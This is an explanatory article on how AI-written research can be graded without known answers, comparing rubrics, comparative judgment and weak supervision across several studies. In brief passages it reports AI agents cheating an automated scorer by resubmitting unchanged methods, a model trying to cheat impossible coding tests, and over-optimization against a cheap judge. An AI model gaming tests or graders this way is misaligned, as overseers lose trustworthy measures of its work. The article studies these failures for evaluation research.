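# Rubrics versus Weak Supervision for Grading AI-Generated Research Without Reference Solutions

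## Ways of grading research that has no known answer

AI systems now write research proposals, experiment plans, reviews and whole papers, and someone has to judge their quality. Some work is easy to grade. A proof checker can verify a proof, tests can check a program, and a grader can compare a student's answer to a school exercise with a reference solution, which is a known good answer. Open research usually has no reference solution because the answer isn't known in advance, so graders use other methods. They can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, and score each output against it. They can compare two outputs as wholes and pick the better one, which is called comparative judgment. Or they can learn from signs of quality that are noisy but easy to collect, such as citations and review scores.

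The grader may be a human expert or a language model, which researchers call a judge when it is used this way. Its grades can help a reader choose what to read, or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Grading errors do more harm in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader overrates.

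### One plan and four graders

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a language model a task that illustrates the difficulty well. The model reads a short proposal for a project in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan must specify the models, data, metrics and order of steps so that someone could follow it to the letter. One full-time researcher must be able to finish the work in about a week, on a computing budget of $30,000 a month. The plan must also explain why this experiment should come first, given the aim of learning as much as possible per unit of time.

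Suppose that a model has written such a plan and four graders want to mark it.

Grading a first experiment against a reference solution would require the best first experiment, or at least one that experts know to be good, and a rule for deciding whether a different plan is just as good. Nobody has either. Even after a team has finished the project, its records show only how its own first experiment turned out, not how the experiments it passed over would have turned out.

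Grading with a rubric requires someone to write the criteria. A few come directly from the task, such as whether the plan names its models and whether the work fits into a week. The criteria that separate a good plan from a merely complete one depend on the proposal. For a project about detecting lies, for instance, the rubric might require a control condition in which the model is honestly mistaken. An expert has to think of that criterion, but a less expert grader may then be able to check it.

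Comparison requires a second plan for the same proposal and enough judgment to choose between the two, but it doesn't require criteria written in advance. It shows only which plan is better, and the better plan may still be a waste of time.

The last grader is a learned judge, which is trained on earlier plans and the marks reviewers gave them rather than working from instructions alone. It predicts the mark that the new plan would have received. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model fine-tuned on experts' ratings of critiques. The training brought its ratings of unseen critiques closer to the experts' own, mostly because it got better at recognising poor critiques. A learned judge can be no better than the marks it learned from, unless it generalises past their errors.

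Ye and Benton use a holistic score as their standard of quality. Their expert grader, the language model Claude Opus 4.5, writes a detailed report on the plan and then gives it one mark from 0 to 100. A 0 stands for the plan of an uninformed outsider, 50 for that of a median alignment researcher, and 100 for that of a world-class one. The model stands in for a human expert, who could not grade as many plans as training requires.

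### The form of a verdict and its source

The phrase "rubrics versus weak supervision" combines two separate questions. The first is whether the grader scores criteria or compares whole outputs. The second is whether the verdict comes from a careful expert or a cheaper source. All four combinations occur in practice, including experts comparing whole outputs and cheaper sources scoring rubrics.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, used experts for both forms of verdict. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a cheaper source, a very small language model, to compare chat replies. That cell of the table therefore illustrates the method but provides no evidence about grading research.

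| Source of the verdict | Scores against criteria | Comparison of whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | Safety researchers mark a proposal from 1 to 5 with a written rubric (Baig and colleagues) | The same researchers rank three proposals that answer one question (Baig and colleagues) |
| Weaker or cheaper source | A weaker model marks an experiment plan with a rubric that a stronger model wrote (Ye and Benton) | A very small model labels which of two chat replies is better (Wen and colleagues) |

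An expert's choice between two plans reflects strong judgment but carries at most one bit of information, however many hours the expert spent on it. Ten yes-or-no criteria can carry up to ten bits, and a written critique can carry far more, which is the reason Ye and Benton give for collecting written feedback along with scores. A weak model with a rubric gives a detailed verdict, but any part of it may be wrong. The rubric supplies some of the expertise the grader lacks, but not all of it, since a grader that does not understand control conditions may mark that criterion as met wherever the words "control condition" appear.

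Holistic scores fall between the two columns. They apply to the whole output, as comparisons do, but use a fixed scale, so anyone can later turn two scores into a comparison.

### Three uses of "weak supervision"

Weak supervision, broadly, means grading or training with labels that are cheaper, noisier or less informed than a careful expert's judgment. The term covers three practices that fail in different ways.

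Weak supervision, the oldest approach, uses noisy labels in place of true ones. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), imperfect labels come in such volume that quantity may make up for quality. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known system built on this idea. Its users write simple rules, such as one that flags a message as spam, without knowing how accurate each rule is. The software combines the rules' votes into probabilistic labels without using any true labels, and a model then trains on the result. On the data sets tested, none of which involved grading research, these models performed on average within 3.6 percent of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

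For research outputs, the counterparts of these rules are proxy labels such as citations, conference acceptance and reviewers' scores. Adding more labels reduces the effect of random error, but not of an error that all the labels share. If papers on fashionable topics collect more citations regardless of quality, a judge trained on a million citation counts will favour fashionable topics more firmly than one trained on a thousand.

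Weak supervision can also mean using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this setup to prepare for a time when humans have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The hope is that the large model already has much of the knowledge the task requires, so the labels only have to elicit it. The risk is that it learns to imitate the small model's mistakes, which are harder to remove than random noise because they cluster on the examples that are difficult for the small model.

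The third practice is used when good labels are scarce. An expert grades a small sample, a judge model learns to grade as the expert does, and the judge grades everything else. This is Ye and Benton's method for training on experiment plans. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) uses even fewer labels, with a model predicting a single expert's scores from a few proposals that the expert has already scored. The paper argues that this is difficult partly because experts differ from one another and cannot always put their reasons into words. The weakness of this practice is that a judge may be accurate on plans like those the expert saw but badly wrong on the unfamiliar plans that a model starts to write as training changes it.

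### Agreement, chance and the share of the gap

Without a reference solution, researchers usually assess a judge by how often its verdict matches an expert's. This agreement rate means little without knowing the rate expected from guessing. When the task is to pick the better of two plans, random guessing matches the expert's choice half the time, so a judge with 60 percent agreement is ten percentage points above chance.

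With yes-or-no criteria, the chance level depends on how often each grader says yes. An example from medicine comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which compared three leading models as they decided 454 rubric criteria for answers to health questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pair that agreed least, gave the same verdict on 84.4 percent of the criteria. The judges said yes about 40 percent of the time. Two graders who said yes at random at that rate would still agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

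kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives (0.844 − 0.52) / 0.48, which is roughly the 0.67 the paper reports. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two judges with the same blind spot will agree about the things they both miss, so high agreement does not make a verdict correct. Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge that always matched one expert would be copying that expert's quirks. A more sensible target is the rate at which a second expert would agree with the first. Agreement with experts also would not reveal whether a judge had become better than they are.

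For methods of training, the common yardstick is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose a model's plans earn an average of 40 points from an expert before training. If the expert grades every plan during training, the average rises to 60, which is the ceiling. If a cheap judge replaces the expert during training, the expert's average rises to 55. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the cheap judge achieved three quarters of the possible gain. If training continues, the cheap judge's marks keep rising while the expert's average falls to 45, and the PGR drops to 0.25. This is over-optimization, where past a certain point the grade goes up while the real quality goes down. Only the expert's marks show the decline, so a method that saves on expert labels still needs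 some of them to detect it.

PGR figures from different papers are hard to compare because the endpoints differ. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own performance as the baseline, while Ye and Benton use the model's performance before training. A narrow gap between baseline and ceiling also inflates the figure. With a baseline of 40 and a ceiling of 42, a one-point improvement gives a PGR of 0.5. Experimenters can compute PGR only where good grades exist for the test, because they need to know the ceiling.

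### Where failure can be measured, and where it cannot

Grading has become pressing because research is now produced faster than it can be checked. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They find that at every stage of research, AI systems produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct.

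AI agents already make progress on research problems where success can be measured with a number. Wen and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model from a weak model's labels, a problem they chose because performance gap recovered (PGR) on a held-out test measures success directly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

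*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moves on to ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Like PGR, the score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that the method closed, with a perfect result as the ceiling. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that left any one benchmark at its baseline scored zero overall.

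The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, by Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Both differences arise because only the agents had access to the score.

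Even good measures needed safeguards. Improvements to a model on a single benchmark did not generalise. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Much safety research has no known answer, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, to fuzzy tasks, which lack them. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. Most can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, without being able to say exactly how. The troublesome tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

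The main example is whether an advanced AI system is safe. Nobody can responsibly test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the system itself. Combining the evidence is also hard, because ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may look like strong support but all fail if they rest on the same mistaken assumption.

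Science has progressed despite fallible judges. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, before later experiments and theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this history but argue that such correction depends on mistakes coming to light safely. A mistake in alignment research might come to light only after people had deployed a dangerous system. They also argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers miss.

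This last claim is an argument about incentives, and it is hard to test because errors that every reviewer misses are never counted. The figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from cases where someone could check the work, such as impossible coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. For future experiments, they suggest two substitutes for an answer key. One is to use tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot, and treat the specialist's verdict as the truth. The other is to use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the outcome but it is not in the training data. Both limit the test to questions that people have been able to settle.

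## How rubric grading works and what the answer key contributes

In rubric grading, a judge decides which of the weighted criteria an output meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. How well this works depends mostly on what the criteria contain, especially whether they include the answer.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose an expert writes a rubric for the experiment plan on detecting lies. It might have four criteria, which a judge decides as follows.

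| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the models, data and metrics | 2 | Met | 2 |
| One researcher could finish the work in a week | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Has a control condition in which the model is honestly mistaken | 4 | Not met | 0 |
| Says which result would count against the idea | 2 | Met | 2 |

With w for a weight and v for a verdict, which is 1 for a criterion that the plan meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, the formula is:

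score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The plan scores (2 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.6. A rubric with partial credit uses the same formula, with v between 0 and 1.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the verdicts. If the expert had given the control condition a weight of 1, the same verdicts would produce a score of 6/7, or about 0.86. Graders also don't readily agree on how important a criterion is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded how serious it would be to leave particular facts out of a doctor's notes. They barely agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.18. Another pair, working from a written guide to severity, reached 0.66, but the models and facts were also different, which may explain some of the gain.

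Some rubrics also have penalties. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit in which a criterion can carry a negative weight. The toolkit subtracts the penalty from the numerator, leaves the denominator unchanged, and limits scores to between 0 and 1. If the plan loses 3 points for testing its lie detector on the same statements used to tune it, its score falls to (6 − 3) / 10 = 0.3.

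Adding up points lets strengths offset even flaws that should be fatal. Without the control condition, the experiment on lies can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, so its result would mean little, but the plan still gets 0.6. Whoever writes the rubric can counter this with a heavier weight, a penalty or a pass mark, but only if they foresee the flaw.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, the judge grades each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the verdict on the next. The judge can also reply that it can't assess a criterion. In other designs, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a total score, which takes less compute.

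### A ten-point list and a weighted tree

In *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the grader gives each answer a total score. The research set contains problems in physics, chemistry and biology that a scientist might face as one step of a larger project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. The 45 scientists who wrote the problems also supplied a full solution and a ten-point rubric of separate items for each one, and at least two other experts reviewed the result. The public version has 60 problems.

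The judge, GPT-5, reads the answer and the rubric and returns a single score in points. A score of seven or more counts as success. This pass mark makes it harder for an answer to succeed on easy points alone, but it also discards information, since an answer with 6.5 points and an answer with none both fail. Wang and colleagues required that a model's verdicts not differ meaningfully from a human's when both used the rubric. They still consider rubric scores less objective than a check of one number or expression, and dependent on the judge's ability.

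*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) needed much longer rubrics. It tests whether AI agents can rebuild the experiments of a published machine-learning paper from scratch. Each rubric is a tree with a broad statement at the top, such as that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each contribution then has its own branch, which splits into finer and finer requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The trees for all 20 papers end in a total of 8,316 such requirements, and the judge marks each as pass or fail.

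Scores are then combined from the bottom of the tree up, with each branch getting the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. If an agent meets half of the main contribution's equally weighted requirements and all of the minor one's, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625.

The tree matters because some parts of a task split into many more pieces than others. One of the rubrics has 1,963 final requirements, of which 1,815 concern whether code ran and only 22 concern whether the results matched the paper's. If these were a flat list with equal weights, running the code would make up 92 percent of the grade. In a tree, a branch's weight sets its share of the score, however many requirements it contains.

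Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed the draft over several rounds. One of the paper's authors then checked and corrected it, and clarified details that the paper had left vague. The process took several weeks per paper, and the team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Even so, Starace and colleagues point out that many rubrics for the same paper would be equally valid, because whoever writes one has to choose what matters and how much.

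The agents have no access to the rubric. The judge receives the paper, the requirement it is grading and the relevant files from the agent's work. To test judges, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. The model they chose, o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes that it finds. Grading one attempt cost about $66, while an expert would need an estimated 12 hours. Starace and colleagues call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human, though less accurate than an expert.

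### Taking the answer away

In both designs, someone has already solved the problem, and the judge can see the solution. One of the physics rubrics in *FrontierScience* gives a point for finding a wave's dispersion relation and includes the correct equation. A PaperBench requirement can state the finding the agent's results should show, and the judge also has the paper. If the judge grades well, the reason could be the division into criteria or simply access to the answer.

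Lin (2026) tried to separate the two in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using school examinations rather than research. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, so "rubric" in the title means more than a list of criteria.

The test used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations held between 2024 and 2026. The questions covered eight subjects and required short answers, essays or drawings, and the models described the drawings in words. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of official answers. The same six configurations then judged all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts.

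Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It splits the variation in scores into a part due to differences between answers, a part due to some judges being more generous than others, and a remainder:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that it makes no difference which judge marks an answer. A low ICC can mean that the judges disagree, but it can also mean that they gave every answer much the same mark. In Lin's data, ICC was only 0.466 on six questions whose examiners had published no criteria, yet the judges differed from one another about as much as they did elsewhere. ICC was low because they gave all the answers similar marks, so there was little variance between answers.

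With the full marking standard, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2 percent. More reasoning effort raised Luna's marks as a candidate from 0.790 to 0.934 of the maximum, but changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.006. Six configurations of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave much the same marks as the cheap judges. A panel of six judges was no more reliable on average than a panel of two.

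Lin then had the six cheap judges mark twelve of the questions two more times, once with the official answer but no criteria, and once with only the question and the answer to be marked. In the table below, spread is how far apart the judges placed the six models' answers, taken as the median over the five questions on which the answers clearly differed.

| What the judge had | ICC | Spread, relative to the full standard |
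|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the answer key as well lowered reliability sharply and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. Reasoning effort also began to matter, with high-effort judges staying closer to the marks they had given when they had both the criteria and the key. Without the key, a judge has to be able to answer a question in order to mark it. On a mathematics question and one civics question that judges could work out for themselves, the spread of scores did not shrink, but on questions where they needed the key, it fell to between 30 and 36 percent of its former size.

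Lin concludes that nearly all of the marking standard's benefit comes from the official answer. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that criteria added little for judges who already had the answer. No judges had the criteria without the answer, so the criteria might still have recovered much of what judges lost without it. That untested condition is the relevant one for open research, because an expert can write criteria for a question that nobody has answered.

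Three of the twelve questions happen to come close to grading without a reference solution. They were essay questions for which the examining board had never published official answers, so even the full standard consisted only of criteria. The criteria were detailed, with between 22 and 26 levels of achievement per question, but they did not help the judges tell the essays apart. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another with or without the criteria. The judges may have missed real differences, or the essays may have been equally good. No human marked the essays, so it's impossible to tell which from the data.

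The lack of human raters limits the whole study. The judges marked the blank and official sheets correctly, but most of the difficulty in marking lies between those two ends of the scale. The study is also small, with a single author and examinations in Traditional Chinese, and each judge marked only once in the two extra conditions. Lin did not test the stronger judges without the answer, though they could presumably work out more of the questions for themselves.

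### Answers inside the criteria

Lin's result changes how to interpret the success of rubrics on solved problems. A criterion can state a result, such as the correct equation, or a methodological requirement, such as a control condition. A judge checks a stated result by comparison, which is close to using a reference solution. Rubrics extracted from published papers can also include the papers' findings. For an open question, the criterion can only say that the equation should be correct, and the judge has to work out whether it is. Accuracy figures such as PaperBench's 0.83 come from judges that had the answer, so they probably overstate how well the same judges would do without it. Methodological requirements should carry over better to open questions, because a judge can see that an experiment lacks a control without knowing its result.

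Finance offers a partial test of this reading, because many finance questions have a definite figure as their answer, which a rubric may or may not state. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes rubrics for such questions. One model looks up or calculates the expected values before any response exists, and a model from a different family reopens the sources to check those values. On three sets of questions, Lee and colleagues compared expert rubrics with the system's rubrics and with those from five simpler methods.

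The simpler methods matched the topics of 47 to 95 percent of the experts' criteria but usually left out the value that a correct response should contain. When a match also required the expert's value, the best of them covered about a third of the criteria on two of the sets and 46 percent on the other. *FinAutoRubric* covered 61, 41 and 81 percent.

Lee and colleagues also had the same judges score responses with each rubric, then used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting order with the order under the expert rubric. Tau is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Qworld, which generates criteria from different imagined scenarios and perspectives, matched more of the experts' topics than *FinAutoRubric* did on every set. Yet its rubrics had the lowest tau on every set, with 0.423 against *FinAutoRubric*'s 0.616 on the first. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a criterion without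 its decisive value can't separate a correct response from a plausible wrong one.

That fits Lin's finding, but the same results show that including the experts' values in a rubric is not enough. On all three sets, rubrics from a simpler method that asks a model for a rubric in a single step included more of the experts' values than those from a checklist method called TICK, but TICK's rubrics ordered the responses more as the experts' rubrics did. On the second set, where expert rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't ask for, a method with about half of *FinAutoRubric*'s coverage matched its tau. Choosing the right things to check seems to matter as well as knowing the right values.

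*FinAutoRubric* can supply an answer key because the figures it needs have been published or can be calculated from published numbers. Where a finance question allows more than one defensible conclusion, the rubrics accept any that the response supports well. All six models that Lee and colleagues tested scored highest on these criteria. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, earned 86.5 percent of the points on them and 68.6 percent on factual criteria. Models may be better at building an argument than at finding facts, but generous marking would produce the same pattern, and Lin's judges became more generous when they had no answer to check against.

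None of this evidence comes from open research. Rubrics for open problems at US national laboratories come closer to the case that matters.

### Omissions, disagreement and finer scoring

Even with good criteria, the judge can be wrong about whether they are met. One known weakness is failing to notice omissions. Fox and colleagues studied this in doctors' notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed in a single respect. In some pairs, one note lacked a fact established in the conversation, and in the others, one note contained something added or altered. A judge read the transcript and scored each note. Fox and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

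Across eight judge designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness helped only a little, as did asking it eight times and combining the answers. Omissions are harder to detect because, unlike wrong statements, they give the judge no text to compare with the transcript.

These judges gave one verdict on the whole note. The best of the original scoring designs caught 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.5 percent of the good ones. The remedy was to make the judging more like grading with a rubric. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, and a judge then checked whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6 percent, with 2.7 percent false alarms. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9 percent, with 6.2 percent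 false alarms. Both methods still missed most omissions, particularly when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

A criterion therefore helps a judge notice a gap, because the judge only has to check whether a particular thing is there rather than work out what is missing. This works only for gaps that the rubric's author thought of. Fox and colleagues could draw up their list from a transcript that contained everything the note should record, but an experiment plan has no such source. If no expert has thought of the honestly mistaken model, the rubric won't include it, and a judge looking at the plan as a whole may well not notice that it is absent.

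Judges also disagree about individual criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 weighted rubric criteria from experienced researchers. Three AI systems wrote reports answering the questions, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged every report on every criterion. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 14 to 15 percent of the criteria about listing items or going into depth, and on 27.9 percent of those about critical analysis. This gap is a problem for grading research, where the quality of the analysis is often in doubt.

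Both judges nonetheless put the three systems in the same order. As with noisy labels, combining many verdicts reduces random error but not consistent bias. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, a score based on 14 equally weighted criteria, about the average number here, will typically be off by around 0.08 from that scatter alone. But a judge that passes a third of the criteria it should fail will turn a true score of 0.5 into 0.67, however many criteria the rubric has.

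On ResearcherBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored all three systems higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, by different amounts. It gave OpenAI's system an average of 0.771, while Claude gave it 0.620. If the pass mark for these averages were 0.7, two of the three systems would pass under Gemini and none would pass under Claude. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant under only one judge. Nobody compared these scores with a human expert's, so the figures don't show which judge was more accurate.

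Another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests used university chemistry answers, for which human marks exist. Gemini 3 Flash's grades matched the human graders' on 78.0 percent of yes-or-no criteria, and on 80.7 percent when it was given five marked examples. In earlier work on the same data, a much smaller and older model trained on the human marks reached 86.8 percent.

If verdicts on single criteria are this unsteady, dividing a rubric more finely might not help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of using a model to score work that experts had already marked. The work consisted of school essays, answers about biology, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a score in one step. Others had a model split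 the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or had the judge decide one listed item at a time.

Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the expert's score, as a fraction of the scale. The one-step method usually had the smallest error or was close to it. With GPT-4.1 as judge, splitting the rubric barely changed the error on the essays (0.136 against 0.134) but more than doubled it on the replies to harmful requests, from 0.098 to 0.235. On the biology answers, deciding listed items one at a time raised GPT-4.1's error slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144, but lowered the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.263 to 0.155.

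For the essays, the comparison somewhat favours a judge that gives a single overall mark, because the experts marked them that way too. A model wrote the sub-criteria and an optimizer tuned their weights on artificial examples, so the result is only weak evidence about sub-criteria written by an expert. All the judges were older models that don't reason at length before answering. Starace and colleagues expect the need for finely divided criteria to shrink further as judges become more reliable.

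Itemising helped in the medical study but mostly didn't in RAND's, probably because of what the items added. RAND's sub-criteria restated a rubric the judge already had, while the medical study's list named particular facts to look for, much as an official exam answer does. The form of the questions also seems to matter. Based on their controls, Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list of concrete facts and the rest to requiring a separate verdict on each one.

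## Why real research seldom comes with a rubric

A rubric helps a judge by listing concrete things to check, but rubrics are hard to write when nobody knows the answer. Writing a good one takes skilled people many hours, and they have to choose the criteria before anyone knows what a good answer looks like. Experts also can't put everything they look for into words, and they disagree about how much each quality should count.

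These obstacles bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that most research questions have no rubric, largely because of the cost of writing one. The second, much stronger claim is that no rubric written for them would capture merit, meaning that it would reliably give better research a higher score. A rubric of some kind is always available, since anyone can write one for a research paper in ten minutes by asking for clear methods, a fair baseline and honest reporting.

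### The cost of a rubric that fits one question

Building the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team, most of it at the data company Scale AI, designed the benchmark for "deep research" agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and then write a long report. It has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per request. The work comes to about 28 hours per request, including the time spent writing the request itself. One person drafted the request and the rubric, a second reviewed them and revised them with the first, and a third made a final check.

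The best of the three agents tested, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7 percent with partial credit and 61.5 percent without. Between 45 and 50 percent of all failures concerned either the synthesis of several sources or implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect although the request doesn't mention them. The agents date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that detailed criteria can reveal faults in well-written, well-organised reports.

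A rubric for real research would probably take more than 28 hours. The experts in this project had strong backgrounds in science or engineering, but they weren't specialists in the subject of each request, and many requests concerned everyday matters such as consumer choices. The rubrics in *PaperBench* took several weeks each.

Sharma and colleagues had a model do some of the rubric writing by expanding human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples. This lowered agreement between the best model judge and human graders, measured by F1 on yes-or-no verdicts, from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56. Short, concrete examples inside the criteria raised agreement slightly. The longer wording probably shifted the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. A model that writes a rubric from scratch, which they did not try, might do better.

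A live research question is usually asked once, so a rubric written for it has little further use after someone has answered it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade AI-written legal work, describes the common assumption that rubrics are costly to create but easy to automate and reuse afterwards. This is the usual defence of the expense, and it fits a benchmark, where every new system is given the same questions.

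A team can also skip the rubric and ask an expert to read the work. The safety researchers who marked proposals for Baig and colleagues had 90 minutes for a first look at 15 short proposals, or six minutes each. At that pace, one researcher could mark 280 proposals in 28 hours. Such quick marks are noisy, and a full paper takes much longer to read, but a team choosing between three plans would still be wasting its time on a rubric. Writing one is more worthwhile in reinforcement learning, where a model may attempt the same question thousands of times. The effort involved is therefore a good explanation of why rubrics are rare, but it gives little reason to think they wouldn't work.

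### Choosing criteria before anyone knows the answer

Anyone who writes a rubric for an open question has to guess what a good answer will contain. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines this problem in universities, for essays, projects and other work that has no single right answer. Sadler contrasts scoring by preset criteria with holistic grading, in which the teacher judges the whole work first and gives reasons afterwards. In conversations with academics, Sadler repeatedly found that teachers would read a piece of work and realise that its quality depended on something the criteria left out. Strictly, they must ignore it, but many adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression, so the rubric only appears to have produced the grade.

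Sadler's explanation is that any usable list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists for written work typically have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. A longer list would not solve the problem, because qualities also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a pair can matter more than either quality alone. In research, for instance, a bold claim is a strength if the evidence is good but a serious fault if the evidence is weak.

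Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list passes only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or find a work that does well on every criterion but isn't good.

A sensible rubric for research can fail on both counts. Suppose an expert writes the rubric below for a study on building a lie detector for language models, before anyone has run the study. Two teams then submit reports.

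| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector tells lies from true statements at least 90 percent of the time | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Its accuracy holds on topics that it was not tuned on | 3 | Met | Not met |
| It does not flag honest mistakes as lies | 3 | Met | Met |
| The report gives enough detail to repeat the work | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | 12 | **1.00** | **0.42** |

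Both teams built the same detector. Team B also tested it on obscure true statements, and it flagged most of them as lies, so its accuracy fell to little better than guessing. Further tests showed that the detector responds to how often a statement appears in the model's training data. It doesn't flag honest mistakes, but only because common misconceptions also appear often in that data. Report B is much more valuable because it shows that the detector in Report A doesn't detect lies at all, and that other detectors tested in the same way may not either.

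The criteria were sound when the expert wrote them. It would be easy to add one about obscure true statements now, but only because we have seen Report B. The expert could instead have included a broader criterion, such as whether the result should change how other researchers work. That would have rewarded Report B, but a judge would need an expert's grasp of the field to apply it, and would in effect be giving a holistic verdict on the report.

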